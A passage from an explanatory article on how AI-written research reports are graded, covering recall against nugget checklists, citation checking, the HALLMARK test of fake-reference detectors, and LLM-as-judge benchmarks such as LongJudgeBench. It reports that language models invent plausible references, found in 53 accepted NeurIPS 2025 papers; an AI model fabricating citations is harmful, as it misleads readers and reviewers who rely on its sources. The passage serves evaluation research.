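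Out of every 100 pairs, the model found 72 and missed 28, but only about 8 of those 28 were real. If the 72 it found were all correct, its actual recall was 72/80, or 90%. Judging the model only against the original labels would have put its recall at 72% and made it look much worse than it was, as happened with the experts in *STORYSUMM*.

Samuel and colleagues also used a collection from a 2024 TREC test of generated answers, where they counted an article as relevant if the model found any nugget in it. Compared with human relevance labels, this method had a recall of 90% but a precision of only 69%. The model may therefore have credited some articles with facts they don't contain, which would make a search look more complete than it was.

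### Checking citations

Citations let a grader check a report one sentence at a time. The grader opens the cited page and decides whether it supports the sentence, without searching the rest of the collection.

The method works well for the sentence about the 9-point drop, because trial A is enough to confirm it. It is less useful for "Herbal tea lowers blood pressure." If that sentence cites trial A, the citation supports the claim, even though the other trials show that the claim is misleading. A sentence such as "most trials found a benefit" is harder still to check, because the grader has to open all five trials to confirm the count and also know that there are no other trials.

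A grader must check that a cited work exists before checking whether it supports the claim. Language models sometimes invent plausible references, and an audit found such references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) used 2,526 labeled entries to test tools that detect false references. Some entries were invented, and others had mistakes such as a wrong venue or swapped authors. The test covers only whether a reference is real and correctly described, not whether the work supports the sentence that cites it.

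The tools differed most in how often they flagged correct references. These false-alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. Claude Opus 4.7, working without a database, caught 90.6% of the false references and flagged 15.4% of the correct ones. Suppose a report has 100 references and 2 of them are false. At those rates, the model would flag:

0.906 × 2 + 0.154 × 98 = 1.8 + 15.1 = about 17 references

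A person would have to look up all 17 to find about two real problems. Letting models search databases didn't solve this, because the models tended to flag a reference after one failed search. When GPT-5.1 could use three databases, it caught more false references, but its false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%.

Rule-based software combined with a language model did much better. The software checked every reference first and passed only the uncertain ones to the model. The best version caught 99.0% of the false references and flagged 3.7% of the correct ones. But Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed the software alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit. They also point out that the ranking of the tools depends on what counts as a false reference. Conferences haven't agreed on whether to count a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

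### Rubrics and judges for long reports

Nuggets and citations don't cover qualities such as the depth of an analysis, so graders use rubrics, which are written criteria for awarding points. DeepResearch Bench, for example, has questions written by experts in 22 fields. For part of this test, three experts each graded 200 Chinese-language reports by four research agents. They scored each report out of 100 for comprehensiveness, out of 100 for insight, and likewise for following instructions and readability. Their agreement was 68.4%, so even experts often differ about which report is better.

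In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges can reproduce such grades. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets of human judgments on texts that average about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and creative writing. They tried eight judges with four kinds of prompt, some with a rubric and others with a reference such as an expert's report. The main measure is how often the judge agrees with people, usually about which of two texts is better.

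The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, agreed with people 67.4% of the time on average. All 32 combinations averaged 56.4%, while guessing between two texts would get about 50%. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison was GPT-5.2, so later judges may do better.

Rubrics raised the judges' average agreement on DeepResearch Bench from 54.8% to 70.8%. They helped less on a new set of 640 reports that Chen and colleagues collected, where agreement rose from 41.8% to 47.9%. These reports were in Chinese or English and kept their original tables, figures and layout. People graded them for structure, presentation and bias, so neither set of human grades is a full check of the facts, and a judge can match the grades without checking whether a report is true.

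A judge can give a long report a high score even when it barely answers the question. In one example, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report had about 12,000 tokens on simulation software and related topics, but only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 points, compared with a human score of 5.87. In another case, the user asked about one data-transfer method and the report mainly described a different one with a similar name. The judge also failed to distinguish the two and gave the report 8.85 points, compared with a human score of 5.37.

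When Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by report length, the judges' agreement with people fell with length for some datasets but not for others. Medical reviews showed no clear pattern, and the judges did badly on them at every length. On average, they agreed with people only 49.8% of the time about which of two medical reports was more insightful. GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent answers on 55.6% of these pairs when the order of the two reports was switched.

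These medical reports come from earlier work on the *MetaSyn* project, so the contrast with *MetaSyn*'s own results is useful. A judge given the published answer could recognize the direction of a conclusion about as reliably as people could, but judges comparing the insight of two long reports did no better than chance. Insight is partly a matter of taste, but the comparison also suggests that graders should ask narrow questions wherever they can.

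### What the grader has to read

The narrow questions differ in how much of the collection a grader needs to know:

| Question | What the grader needs |
|---|---|
| Is the cited work real? | Its entry in a database |
| Does the cited page support the sentence? | The sentence and that page |
| Does the report contain a required fact? | The report and the checklist |
| Which facts belong on the checklist? | The whole collection |
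| Did the report leave out relevant studies? | The whole collection and the rules for including studies |
| Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? | All relevant studies and how much weight each deserves |

For the last three questions, most of the medical tests rely on experts who have already read the collection. A systematic review takes 67 weeks on average, so few graders could do one themselves. But once a review exists, researchers can use it to grade any number of models.

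The answers also go out of date. Xie and colleagues looked at 1,135 articles that their search tool had ranked highly but the original reviewers had not included. More than half (627) had appeared after the year the reviewers finished their search. If a large new trial reverses the evidence on a treatment, a model that finds it and changes its conclusion will lose points for disagreeing with the older review. A grader therefore has to limit the model to studies that the reviewers could have found, or update the review first.
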